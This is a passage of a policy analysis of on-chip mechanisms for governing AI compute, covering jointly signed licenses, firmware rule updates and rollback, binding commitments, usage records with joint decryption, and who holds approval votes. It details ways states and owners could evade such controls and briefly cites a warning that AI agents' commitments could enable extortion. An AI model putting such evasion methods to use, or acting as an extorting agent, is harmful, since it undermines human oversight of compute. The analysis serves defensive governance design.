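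Designers could also reduce the number of signatures by having the approver sign a single hash computed from all of a chip's nonces. Each block would then need about ten intermediate hashes to confirm that its own nonce was included, and some extra circuitry to check them. For Petrie's million chips, this would cut the load to 23 signatures a second. The firmware design already needs only one license per chip, so with weekly renewals, all 20.2 million chips would generate about 33 requests a second.

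People could not keep up with any of these rates, so routine signing has to be automatic. If an official spent one minute on each of 2 billion daily licenses, a government would need more than four million officials working eight-hour days. A million chips that each needed one signature twice a day would still require more than 4,000 officials.

### Who consents when a machine signs

In practice, officials would approve an instruction and a computer would carry it out. The instruction might be to sign licenses until 30 June for 80,000 listed device IDs at one data center. Governments could also vote on a named training run. Five of them might spend a month examining an application to use 100,000 chips. If they approved it, their computers would issue 200 million licenses a day under Petrie's assumptions, so one vote would lead to 18 billion licenses over a 90-day run.

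Automation also changes what happens when a government does nothing. The chip's logic halts when its license runs out, but the signing computer keeps signing new licenses until somebody tells it to stop. A government distracted by an election would go on authorizing a training run that its ministers had stopped following. The governments could correct this by making the signing instructions expire too, so that ministers had to reconfirm them every month or quarter, but each reconfirmation would give a government another opportunity to demand something in exchange.

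Relying on the same data would undermine the purpose of having several signers. Checking who owns millions of chips is expensive, so the approvers might all connect their signing computers to one database. A thief would still have to steal several keys to forge a license, but anyone who could alter the database could get all the signatures without stealing any keys. For the signatures to represent separate judgments, at least some of the approvers would have to collect their own evidence, with their own inspectors or intelligence services.

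The people who run the signing computers would also have considerable power. An engineer could pause one and withhold a government's approval before any minister knew. Intruders who took over the machine could obtain valid licenses without extracting the key. Petrie recommends secure storage devices and strict physical access, which protect the key but do not establish that a request should be signed.

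### Refusing licenses to missing chips

The most obvious reason to refuse a license is that the chip has disappeared. Petrie proposes that regulators stop issuing licenses for chips that inspectors find missing from a data center. Those chips would work only until their existing licenses ran out, and smugglers would have to keep submitting false applications.

A smuggler might be able to trick approvers into signing licenses. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips, set them up in a data center in Malaysia for inspectors to see, and later sent them to China. Under a licensing system, the shell company could have kept requesting licenses from Malaysia and forwarding them to China. The approvers would have kept signing until somebody noticed that the data center was empty. CNAS therefore recommends combining licenses with another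 form of verification, such as checking a chip's location by timing its replies to a server at a known place.

Approvers would also need a reliable list of where each chip should be. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses a registry that would require a report whenever a chip changes hands or goes out of service. Reports from sellers could add to it. The US Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. But any registry would start with large gaps. Of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, public research has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Refusing a license would not stop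 most of these chips from running, because they were presumably built without a licensing mechanism and smugglers are unlikely to add one through a firmware update.

In Petrie's main off-switch design, approvers cannot tell which chip a license request came from, because the nonce is random and the block has no secret key to sign its request. Suppose a company with 100,000 licensed chips secretly sells 1,000 of them. It could mix the buyer's nonces with its own, and the total would still match 100,000 chips. If the approvers discovered the sale and signed 1% fewer licenses, the company could still decide which chips went unlicensed. The firmware design avoids this by naming the device in each license. One of Petrie's alternative blocks similarly builds a permanent ID into its nonce.

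Another difficulty with sharing the decision is that someone has to determine whether a chip is really missing. A government could falsely report a rival's chips as stolen to shut them down. Requiring only one of five signatures, an option Petrie and colleagues mention, would protect the rival but would also let a government that had received smuggled chips license them itself. If three of five signatures were required, that government would need two accomplices, but a false report would work if three governments backed it.

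The approvers might therefore want proof that no one was secretly licensing missing chips. Petrie and colleagues observe that a government can easily prove it has issued a license by producing it, but that proving it has not issued one is technically harder. How many governments would have to prove this depends on how many signatures a license needs. If it needs three of five, proof from any three governments that they have not signed shows that a missing chip has no valid license. If one signature is enough, all five governments have to prove they have not signed.

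## Changing the rules on chips already in use

A ruleset, unlike a license, applies to every chip that carries it, so changing a ruleset means getting new firmware onto perhaps millions of machines whose owners may not want it. Aarne and Petrie set out a basic procedure in which every approver signs the new firmware, which contains an expiry date, for example three months away. Owners have to install the next version before the current one expires, or their chips lock down.

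Brazil, China, the European Union, India and the United States might make AI chips refuse to train any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, then later want to lower the limit to 3 × 10²⁵. Governments already revisit similar thresholds in ordinary law. Ansari recounts that the EU AI Act puts extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and includes a procedure for updating that figure. The United States introduced reporting rules based on a compute threshold in October 2023 and revoked them in January 2025. If every approver had to sign a change, a new American government could not drop a limit built into chips so easily. It could refuse to sign later updates, but American chips would go on enforcing the current limit until their firmware expired, and then they would lock down.

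### From proposal to enforcement

Suppose the chips are running version 12 of the firmware, which expires on 30 June. One government proposes the lower limit in January, and by mid-April all five have agreed and their engineers have written version 13. Since the code is open source, each government can read it, compile it, and confirm that the result has the same fingerprint as the file it is about to sign. All five sign, and a public website carries the file and the signatures. When an owner loads them, the guarantee processor counts the signatures, confirms that 13 is higher than 12, and restarts under the new rule. From then on, it blocks any operation that would take a model's total above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (Nobody has built hardware that can do this yet. Ansari rates on-chip compute metering as still requiring research and development.)

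A training run that had already used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would stop as soon as its chips installed version 13. In the compute limit that Petrie and colleagues sketch, the processor also blocks work that merges or further processes earlier results, so owners could no longer fine-tune older models that exceeded the new limit. If the governments wanted to stop only new models, they would have to write an exemption, and the chips would need some way to recognize old models, such as a list of fingerprints.

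A developer might also train up to the limit, export the unfinished model, and bring it back later disguised as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest a waiting period, perhaps three months, before unexplained outside data can enter a large workload. Under the new limit, a developer aiming for 10²⁶ FLOP would have to train in four stretches, and the three waits between them would add nine months. If the wait were only a day, the limit would hardly matter. The governments therefore have to agree on the waiting period as well as the limit.

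Another weakness is that chips can keep running the old firmware until it expires. At 40% of their rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. A developer could wait until the governments signed version 13 in mid-April, start a run that the new rule would forbid, and finish it in May while still on version 12. The governments couldn't bring the deadline forward, because version 12 already contains its expiry date. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about a month for the earliest firmware, when bugs are most likely, and longer ones as it stabilizes. They say lifetimes might have to shorten again if AI develops so fast that the rules need frequent changes.

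### Fewer signatures for moving a number

Changing one limit would be slow if five governments had to inspect a whole new firmware version. The tiered thresholds that Petrie and Aarne suggest would avoid this delay, because the firmware could read the limit from a separate parameter file that needs fewer signatures.

For example, a firmware update might need signatures from four of five governments, while a new parameter file needs only three. If the firmware accepts any training limit between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, three governments could lower the limit to 3 × 10²⁵ without anyone writing new code. The other two could block a firmware update but not this change. If the three tried to set the limit at 10²⁴, the chips would reject the file, and the three would need a fourth government to sign a firmware update changing the range.

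The range needs a minimum above zero, because otherwise three governments could stop all training without changing the firmware. The waiting period for outside data needs a minimum for the same reason, since a small majority could otherwise abolish the limit in effect by cutting the period to zero. Ranges also go out of date. Ansari reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. A limit that rose at that rate would cross a tenfold range in 20 months, after which the governments would need a whole-system vote to raise it further.

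A fast track for security repairs would leave less time for somebody to exploit a hole while the governments argue. Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that secretly finds a way to break the rules on a very large number of chips and then refuses to sign any further changes, leaving every other state bound. But a chip cannot distinguish a repair from a rule change, because both arrive as new code. If three signatures were enough for anything labeled a repair, three governments could pass any rule change by calling it one. A parameter file is safer because it contains only numbers, and code that a larger majority has approved determines what those numbers can do.

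Splitting the rules across two files creates some new openings for attack. The Update Framework lists mix-and-match attacks, which combine files that were never current at the same time. Suppose firmware version 13 counts a developer's preliminary experiments toward the limit and version 12 does not. If the governments set a generous limit to allow for those experiments, an owner could load that limit onto a chip still running version 12 and train a larger model than anyone intended. Each parameter file should therefore name the firmware version it belongs to. The Update Framework also describes fast-forward attacks, in which someone gives a file such a high version number that every later file looks out of date. Three governments could do this to make their preferred limit permanent, unless the firmware accepted only the next number in sequence.

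### Making owners install the update

Voluntary updates are enough when the hardware only certifies what its owner has done. But if the governments want the chips to block larger runs, voluntary updates won't work, because an owner who prefers the old limit can decline them.

Petrie and Aarne describe another way to force the change besides expiring firmware, in which each operating license specifies a minimum firmware version. The chip stops if it has gone too long without a license, or if its latest license requires a higher version than the one it is running. With weekly licenses, the governments could make version 13 compulsory about a week after signing it, instead of waiting for 30 June. More frequent licenses are more trouble for operators, especially at sites with no internet connection. For these sites, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction,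 so that licenses can come in and nothing can leak out. This would work with licenses that governments issue in advance, but not with Petrie's off-switch, which has to send its random numbers out before it can receive a license.

Using licenses to enforce updates also conflicts with the idea of letting one government's signature be enough for a license, which would protect each state from a shutdown by the others. A government that disliked the new limit could keep licensing its own chips with version 12 as the minimum, and those chips would never have to change. The governments could prevent this by requiring, alongside each license, a regular statement of the minimum version signed by several of them. But chips would then stop if the statements stopped, which would again expose each state to a shutdown by the others.

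Either method needs a reliable measure of time. If a chip counts processor cycles instead of reading a clock, its owner can save unused cycles by switching the chip off. A chip switched off in April with two months of cycles left under version 12 would still have them the following April. Petrie and Aarne suggest that usage reports might reduce this risk.

Governments could also make old firmware inconvenient without making it expire. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips used for AI research share advanced models only with chips that can attest to sufficiently recent firmware. An owner could then keep the old version indefinitely but would miss out on the newest models. This would give governments decent leverage over companies that run other people's models, but much less over a state that trains its own.

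### The advantage of installing last

Rollback protection is supposed to stop a chip's owner from returning to an earlier firmware version after an update, but existing designs usually treat the owner as trusted. Caliptra is an open-source security module that Aarne and Petrie mention as a possible basis for a flexHEG. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, which covers Caliptra's firmware among other components, the minimum acceptable version is stored in fuses that can change only once. The minimum can be lower than the version running, so a device on version 10 with a minimum of 7 can still return to 7, 8 or 9. Whoever deploys the device chooses when to raise the minimum permanently.

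A cloud company needs to be able to return to earlier firmware if an update crashes its servers. In an agreement between rival states, however, this ability would let an owner install version 13, attest to it, return to version 12, and train a larger model. CHIPS Alliance also lists a one-bit fuse in Caliptra that turns off version checking. A flexHEG would have to keep the owner from controlling either rollback or this fuse. It might also run out of fuses, since Caliptra has 128 bits for the firmware's security version. If each new minimum version used one bit, monthly updates would use them all in under 11 years and weekly updates in about two and a half.

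Aarne and Petrie point out that if rollback is blocked, a state can quietly delay installation until the others have finished, and for a while it will be the only one able to break the new rules. Suppose four of the governments update their chips on 1 May and the fifth waits until 30 June. Developers in the fifth country have 60 days in which nobody else can train a model above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 100,000 H100s, that is just long enough to train two models of 10²⁶ FLOP, one after the other. The other four governments can see this happening if they have demanded attestations, but they can't roll back their own chips.

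If every state expects this, they will all wait until the last few days of June. One remedy would be to write a starting date into version 13. Chips that installed it early would keep applying the old limit until 30 June, and then every chip would switch together. States would gain nothing by waiting, but they could all use the old limit until the deadline. The remedy also depends on each chip having a clock that its owner cannot tamper with. Urgent security repairs couldn't use a delayed start, so the last state to install one would still be able to exploit the hole for longest.

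### Rules that can only loosen

The procedure described so far protects the governments from one another better than it protects chip owners from the governments. If all five approvers want an abusive rule, they can sign it and force every owner to install it. Aarne and Petrie consider one safeguard called a ratchet, which lets rules become more permissive but never stricter. This is easy to check when the rule is a single numerical limit, because the chip only has to reject any limit lower than the current one. For more complicated rules, the simplest ratchet is to let owners refuse updates, on the assumption that they will accept only those that leave them better off.

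Letting owners refuse updates would give them only limited protection against new restrictions. A government could bundle an unwelcome restriction with a feature that owners badly want, and many would accept both. Owners could also refuse to install a fix for a flaw that was letting them evade the original rules.

A ratchet would also rule out the change in the worked example, since the governments could never lower the limit from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁵. They would have to start with strict rules and relax them. Aarne and Petrie can imagine this happening after a major AI accident, if governments agreed that the danger was real but had little idea of its extent. The first ruleset might ban every workload above a moderate amount of computation, and later updates would add exceptions for types of work that had proved safe. Nearly all the world's existing chips would lack these restrictions, so the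 new chips might go first to data centers that only run approved models. Research would gradually move onto the new chips after a pause in frontier development.

Even a strict starting limit could become too loose. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a limit that stayed fixed for three years would end up allowing models that had originally needed eight times as much. A ratchet would also prevent the governments from adding controls they had left out at the beginning, such as operating licenses, which is what makes it attractive to chip owners.

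### Writing limits on future rules

A more selective safeguard would allow stricter rules in general but forbid certain kinds, such as rules that make chips report on their users. A bottom layer of firmware would reject any new ruleset that contained a forbidden rule, even if all five governments had signed it. This layer would have to be unchangeable, because otherwise the governments could sign one update to remove it and a second to impose the forbidden rule.

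Petrie and colleagues think that terms such as "phoning home" would need exact definitions, but even that one is hard to define. Suppose no rule may make a chip send information to an authority. The governments could get around this by requiring an operating license. The chip would send nothing on its own, but it would stop working unless its owner passed on a random number and brought back a signed reply. A broader definition that ruled out making a chip depend on outside messages would cover the license, but it would also prohibit location checks and compulsory updates, including those that fix security holes.

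A kill switch is hard to define. A training limit of zero is a kill switch and a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP presumably isn't, but there is no obvious place to draw the line between them. A competent back door may look exactly like an ordinary programming mistake. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that anyone could define precisely enough a ban on rules that favor or disadvantage particular states.

Good definitions would not be enough either, because the bottom layer has to determine whether a new ruleset satisfies them. If a ruleset can be any program, this is impossible in general. Rice's theorem, a 1950s result in computer science, shows that no procedure can always determine from a program's code how the program will behave. Engineers could avoid the problem by allowing only rulesets written in a simple, restricted language. Petrie and colleagues think the language would have to be general enough to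 give future rulemakers some flexibility, yet simple enough for people to reason about what would count as a back door. A language that could express only compute limits would be easy to check, but governments might need a different kind of rule in five years.

Any mistake in the bottom layer would be permanent. If the layer was too strict, it might reject a repair that all five governments had signed, and the chips would keep running firmware with a known vulnerability. If it was too lax, the governments could write their abusive rule in a form it didn't recognize. Petrie and Aarne see the same drawback in any irrevocable fallback version, since nobody could patch a vulnerability in it without the users' cooperation. An owner who knew of one could let a license lapse to drop the chip into the fallback.

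The public keys permanently wired into Petrie's off-switch carry a similar risk, because quantum computers or new mathematics might break the signature scheme. Petrie's mix of different security blocks is meant to limit the damage. Engineers could similarly build several independent rule-checkers and require all of them to accept an update. This would make an abusive rule less likely to get through, but each extra checker would also make a legitimate repair more likely to fail.

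The governments might prefer human review because people can recognize abuse that no formal definition covers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international or multilateral body that would set compute limits, certify hardware, and oversee firmware updates so that they do not weaken enforcement or introduce vulnerabilities. Review by such a body would avoid the unchangeable layer, but it would offer little to a chip owner who fears the governments, because the body's job would be to keep the controls strong.

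### Owners who bind their own chips

Binding commitments, in which owners temporarily lock their own chips to a ruleset, avoid giving anyone else the power to make rules. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or costly, and calls it credible when others believe the actor will follow through. In a flexHEG, the lock would make backing out difficult, and the attestation would give others reason to believe the owner will follow through.

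Suppose the United States and China each have a million AI chips and want to limit training to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They could take turns locking their chips, as Petrie and colleagues suggest. The United States locks 100,000 chips for six months, China checks the attestations and locks 100,000 of its own, and they continue until all the chips are locked. If China stopped cooperating, the United States would have at most 100,000 more chips locked than China. If both sides promised to renew the locks two months before they expired, each would have two months' warning if the other failed to renew.

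If each lock lasted six months from the day it began, the country that locked its chips first would also have them unlocked first, while some of its rival's chips were still locked. Setting every lock to end on the same date would avoid this.

This arrangement protects owners much better than a common ruleset does. No group of governments can impose a new restriction on an unwilling owner, and a bad rule expires when the commitment ends. But nobody can tighten the rules for everyone. If a new danger emerged in the second month, each owner could add a stricter lock to its own chips but could only ask the others to do the same.

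Binding commitments remove the need for an outside rulemaker, but security repairs still require some shared authority over the firmware. If an owner could install any firmware, it could install a version that ignored the lock. If only the chip's manufacturer could sign firmware, the manufacturer could release favored customers from their promises. The two sides might require both of their signatures on any update until the locks expired (a two-of-two approval rule), but either could then block a repair.

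Locks that hold a chip's owner to a commitment need stronger hardware than verification does. Petrie and Aarne think it is enough for verification that tampering with many chips leaves evidence, because the other side can respond once it finds out. An owner who wants to escape a commitment may not care about being caught, so the chip's enclosure has to disable the chip before anyone can remove the lock.

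Even a perfect lock covers only the chips that have it, and Aarne and Petrie observe that an owner willing to break the rules openly could move its work to ordinary chips. They see more promise in a commitment that the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that training produces) can never leave an approved group of chips. That would prevent the owner from fine-tuning the model elsewhere in ways the rules forbid, though the owner could still train a new one from scratch.

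A commitment that works can also be dangerous for the party that made it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that commitments made by AI systems could leave people with no recourse in a crisis and could enable extortion and brinkmanship. Extortion seems less of a worry with locked chips, because a ruleset can only prevent work, whereas an AI agent might be able to carry out a threat. The loss of recourse applies fully to locked chips, since a state that discovered a rival's secret data center two months into a six-month commitment would have to wait four months before it could use its own chips to respond. Shorter commitments would reduce that risk but give the other side less assurance.

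## Opening usage records and auditing the approvers

Usage records show what a chip has already done, whereas licenses, rulesets and binding commitments control what it can do next. Governments would want these records most when they suspect that somebody has evaded the other controls. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang observe in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that regulators who apply compute thresholds currently depend on developers' own reports, because no technical method for verifying training exists.

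### What a chip could record

A complete copy of a chip's memory would be enormous and expose the model. Petrie and Aarne describe a version in which the hardware stores only hashes of memory snapshots taken at random moments. A hash reveals practically nothing about the model, but the owner can't later produce a different snapshot that matches it. In an audit, the developer hands over the full snapshots, along with the code and data that took the chip from one to the next. The auditors recompute the hashes and can rerun part of the work to check whether it produces the result the developer claimed.

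A log of kernels (the small programs that tell an AI chip which operations to perform) would give auditors a fuller history. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate 10 kernels a second at about a kilobyte each. For 100,000 chips, that is a gigabyte a second, or nearly 8 petabytes over a 90-day run. Each chip's share, about 78 gigabytes, would fit on a cheap drive. However, skilled engineers might need a long time to check that a developer had not disguised forbidden work as something innocent.

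Signed receipts are much smaller because they contain only what a particular claim requires. Suppose three data centers train one model under the five governments' limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, contributing 8 × 10²⁴, 11 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The guarantee processor that handles the finished model adds up their receipts to get 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then signs a new receipt stating only that the model with this fingerprint took less than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. An outsider who checks the signature doesn't learn the true total or how many data centers took part.

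Adding up receipts can count the same operations twice when chips pass results back and forth. If one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and returns it, the first chip might add the 3,000 on the returned receipt to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having every receipt carry a table with one row per chip. A chip that receives a table compares it with its own and keeps the higher figure in each row, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A table for a million chips takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that the chips already exchange.

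A receipt for one model is not evidence about other models. To prove that it trained nothing larger, a developer would have to account for all its chips' time, including idle hours. If receipts covered 95% of what 100,000 H100s could do in six months at 40% of their rated speed, the missing 5% would be enough to train another model up to the 3 × 10²⁵ limit. Ansari rates both flexHEG receipts and snapshot-based proofs of training as still needing research and development.

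### Checking a record without reading it

Receipts work only for claims that a processor can check automatically. Judging whether a model is safe may require someone to look at the underlying records. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a representative of the other side could read them in a controlled room, under supervision, and leave with only what they remember. Some governments may find even this too revealing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that re-running a declared workload requires access to its code, and that such information could one day be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

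Several designs therefore let a machine read the records and give people only the verdict. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes a data center that both sides have verified and that runs privacy-preserving checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes how to collect evidence for such a facility without modifying the AI chips. Devices on the cables into the operator's data center would hash everything that enters or leaves. The inspector would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. The inspector could later pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to the verified facility. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges would catch it with 96% probability, however many records there were. The design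 still needs testing, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar device called an information barrier, which lets an instrument take sensitive measurements of a warhead without showing them to anyone. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that both sides then have to establish that the barrier itself works properly and has no hidden functions. A facility for AI records would have the same problem. Lawfare describes a small demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties inspected code together and then ran it on private data from several organizations. Those parties were cooperating, however, and rival states would have to worry about hardware sabotage.

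Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need for a trusted facility. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that such proofs are possible for frontier training, although earlier work that Ansari reviews found them too inefficient at that scale.

With a trusted facility, governments could vote on whether to run a checking program on the records instead of whether to disclose them. The facility would run the program only if enough approvers had signed the program's fingerprint. The approvers would also have to limit the number of questions, because a government could keep asking whether a run used less than some amount of computation, halving the possible range each time. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but 20 answers would narrow the figure to about a millionth of the original range.

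### Who keeps the records

The least intrusive arrangement is the flight-recorder model, in which the owner keeps the records until there is an incident. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that keeping usage data would add about 0.01% to the cost of processing it. But the owner could delete the data, and the remaining hashes would be useless for an audit. *Proof-of-Retention* (2026) describes a way to check, a limited number of times, that an organization still has data it promised to keep. The method is a general one for data sharing, but inspectors might adapt it for spot checks on chip owners.

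Keeping all the data is also risky because it may include users' prompts, medical records or classified intelligence. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, ranks the erosion of personal privacy among the worst ways AI governance could fail. Baker and colleagues suggest storing only a sample of the data, or keeping it only briefly, perhaps for days, but data deleted that soon is little help if an incident comes to light months later.

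Petrie and Aarne suggest that regulators could instead receive the logs automatically after a set delay, so that developers worry less about leaking their newest methods. A one-year delay would protect many commercial secrets, but regulators might then learn of a violation a year late. The delay also wouldn't protect the privacy of a patient whose medical history was in the logs.

Another option is to encrypt the records so that only several governments acting together could open them. No published proposal appears to specify joint decryption of AI-chip records. Cankaya and colleagues propose a similar design, but the operator keeps the data, and opening it doesn't require a group of governments. Engineers could probably build a joint scheme from existing parts, mainly a standard technique called threshold decryption, but its suitability for AI chips is an inference from those parts.

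Each guarantee processor would encrypt its log with a new key every day, then lock that key so that opening it required the governments' shared private key. In the earlier toy example of a joint signature, the private key was 7 and three governments held the shares 10, 15 and 22. Suppose the chip stores a random number R with the log and locks the day's key using R⁷, which it can calculate from the public key because of the way it chooses R. The three governments separately compute R¹⁰, R¹⁵ and R²². Whoever combines these multiplies the exponents by 3, −3 and 1, as before, and gets R³⁰⁻⁴⁵⁺²², or R⁷, which opens that day's log. Other days' logs stay closed because they use different values of R.

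A simpler method is for the chip to release a log after counting k signatures on a request that names that log. The chip could then keep a list of every request. But the key to the log would be among the secrets that a chip wipes when tampered with, so the log would become unreadable just when investigators most wanted it. Joint decryption avoids this because the governments hold their shares of the key outside the chip. Under a three-of-five rule, though, three governments with a copy of the encrypted log could open it without the owner or the other two finding out.

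### Why reading is riskier than licensing

Governments can't undo a wrong decision to open a record, because a rival that learns a training method from it will still know the method afterward. By contrast, they can refuse to renew a license they regret issuing, and they can eventually replace a bad ruleset.

Records that nobody has agreed to open are also at risk, because a state can copy the encrypted logs now and decrypt them once it has a quantum computer or enough stolen shares of the key. Replacing the governments' shared key would protect future logs but not those copies. Quantum-resistant cryptography is therefore more urgent for records than for approvals, since governments can stop accepting an old type of signature before anyone learns to forge it.

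Legal protection can't undo a leak either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require the inspecting agency to protect confidential information and impose criminal penalties on staff who leaked it. The penalties might deter an employee acting alone, but a government that had ordered the theft would be unlikely to prosecute its own spy.

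All this favors requiring more signatures to open a record than to issue a license. Refusing to open a record does the owner no harm, though it may leave a violation undiscovered, whereas refusing a license can idle a data center.

### Whether the inspected state should have to consent

If opening records required signatures from four of five governments, a state that had cheated could keep its records closed with the help of one other government, and if all five had to sign, it could block the request alone. The governments could instead exclude the inspected state from the vote and require, say, three of the other four to sign. With joint decryption, each country's chips would then need a separate shared key held by the other four governments, and chips would have to switch keys whenever they moved to another country.

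Overriding the inspected state has some precedent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which, if it entered into force, would let any member request an on-site inspection. The treaty's text requires at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve the inspection, and gives the inspected state no veto. But those inspectors would be looking for signs of an explosion in an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers, whereas memory snapshots could contain a country's best AI model.

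The inspected state may have a veto in practice anyway, because the records are on its territory. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could presume that a state refusing to cooperate had broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. The state could still withhold its records, but it would face consequences for doing so. This remedy is crude, because an honest government protecting a military model might refuse just as firmly as a guilty one, and a guilty one would usually rather be suspected of a violation than let inspectors prove it.

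Smaller steps might settle some cases before a state has to choose between disclosure and refusal. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then run more checks on the suspicious site. If doubts remained, the two sides could let automated tests reveal more than a yes or no, and later let people read the records, starting with the inspected state's own employees. The other side's inspectors would read the code only as a last resort. In an extreme case, they could demand that the state switch off its clusters during the investigation. A pause is expensive but reversible, so a state with valuable secrets might prefer it to disclosure. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the two sides must agree on the steps beforehand, and that the process must end by finding either technical error or malice.

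### Proving that nobody approved in secret

Governments would also want to check what the others had approved. A signature proves that a government gave an approval, but it is harder to prove that a government has not given one in secret, as with licenses for missing chips. Petrie and Aarne think such proof would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key.

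Suppose India keeps its key in three sealed devices, one in use and two backups, each of which numbers every signature it makes. The devices attest that they have made 412, zero and zero signatures, and India publishes all 412 signed files. The other governments can then confirm that none of the files is, for example, an unannounced extension of old firmware. But they can't rule out unpublished signatures if India can't produce one of the backups, or if the key ever existed outside a sealed device. The governments would therefore have to watch one another generate their keys, and allow copying only between devices that record it. Even then, the evidence would cover only known devices. It would miss licenses signed by a thief who obtained the signing keys, and Petrie warns that such a thief could issue unlimited valid licenses.

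Counting signatures is less useful for routine licenses. If a million chips needed licenses, a 1% surplus of signatures would be enough to run 10,000 undeclared chips, and honest owners would also create a surplus whenever they restarted a chip. Joint decryption produces no signature to publish, so the devices holding the shares would have to number each fragment they computed and record which log it was for.

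The governments could make secret approvals useless instead of trying to prove that none exist. Chips would accept an approval only if it came with proof that it appeared in a public log. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) analyzes the two proofs that such logs depend on: that an entry is present, and that entries have only been added since an earlier version. In a log of a billion entries arranged in a tree of hashes, proving that an entry is present would take about 30 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte.

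The log's operator could still keep two versions, one for the governments to inspect and another containing a secret approval for a favored chip owner. To prevent this, chips could require several governments to sign the current state of the log. But if three signatures were enough, the same three governments that approved a secret update could also sign a secret log. If all five had to sign, no smaller group could hide an approval from the rest, but any one government could block every new approval by refusing to sign the log.

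## Who should hold the votes

A chip counts signatures from whichever public keys its makers have installed, so choosing the approvers is a political decision. Petrie and colleagues leave that choice open, allowing control over a chip's rules to rest with anyone from its owner to a quorum of states. Brazil, China, the European Union, India and the United States would be a plausible group of five, but Japan would question its exclusion, as would Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's AI chips.

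### Who has a claim

Chip-producing states have the most practical claim to a vote. They can refuse to build chips with the mechanism, or refuse to build them without it, and nobody can easily put a foreign government's key into a chip if the state where it is made objects. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) starts with these states. It proposes that the United States, China and any other country with advanced chip manufacturing negotiate an agreement and create an agency to oversee AI training and use. Producers have the most leverage before a chip leaves the factory. After that, their leverage depends on holding a key, so they would want one.

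It is hard to say who counts as a producer, though. The dominant companies, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, are based in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands respectively. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has the whole supply chain. Skill at making chips is also weak evidence that a government can judge the danger of an AI model.

Giving Taiwan a vote would be especially difficult, because China would almost certainly refuse to sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests copying Taiwan's position in nuclear arms control. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts international inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States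 and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under a similar arrangement for AI, Taiwan would have the same duties as a member but no vote.

States that host data centers have police, courts and control of the electricity supply. They can seize chips or keep inspectors out, and their hospitals and banks may suffer if a license lapses. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions (groups of data centers that sell computing to outside customers) in 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 of the GPU-equipped regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

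Those counts make hosting look more evenly spread than it is. Gomes also cites Epoch AI data that put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. If votes were allocated in proportion to performance and a measure needed two-thirds of them, the United States could pass anything alone. If every host country had one vote instead, a country with a single modest facility would have as much say as the United States. A developer might offer to build a data center there in return for a favorable vote.

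The leading AI powers, at present the United States and China, can argue that no agreement would work without them. They also have the most to gain from holding each other back, and they share an interest in keeping everyone else behind. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), which draws on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead. Allies would find it easier to agree among themselves, but China would have little reason to put the allies' keys in its own chips.

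Smaller states would suffer from a serious AI accident wherever it happened, which is a good moral argument for giving them a vote. Their bargaining position is weaker, but they can decline to host data centers, and those on smuggling routes can undermine the system by not enforcing it. The main difficulty is that adding 150 keyholders would make negotiation hopeless.

An international agency could offer technical expertise and would have no models of its own to protect. But its only leverage would come from governments, which could pressure its staff. In MIRI's draft, the two leading powers appoint the head of the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall the head at any time. An agency's key might be useful as one of several, but if its signature alone were enough, the agency would become the single keyholder that shared approval is supposed to avoid.

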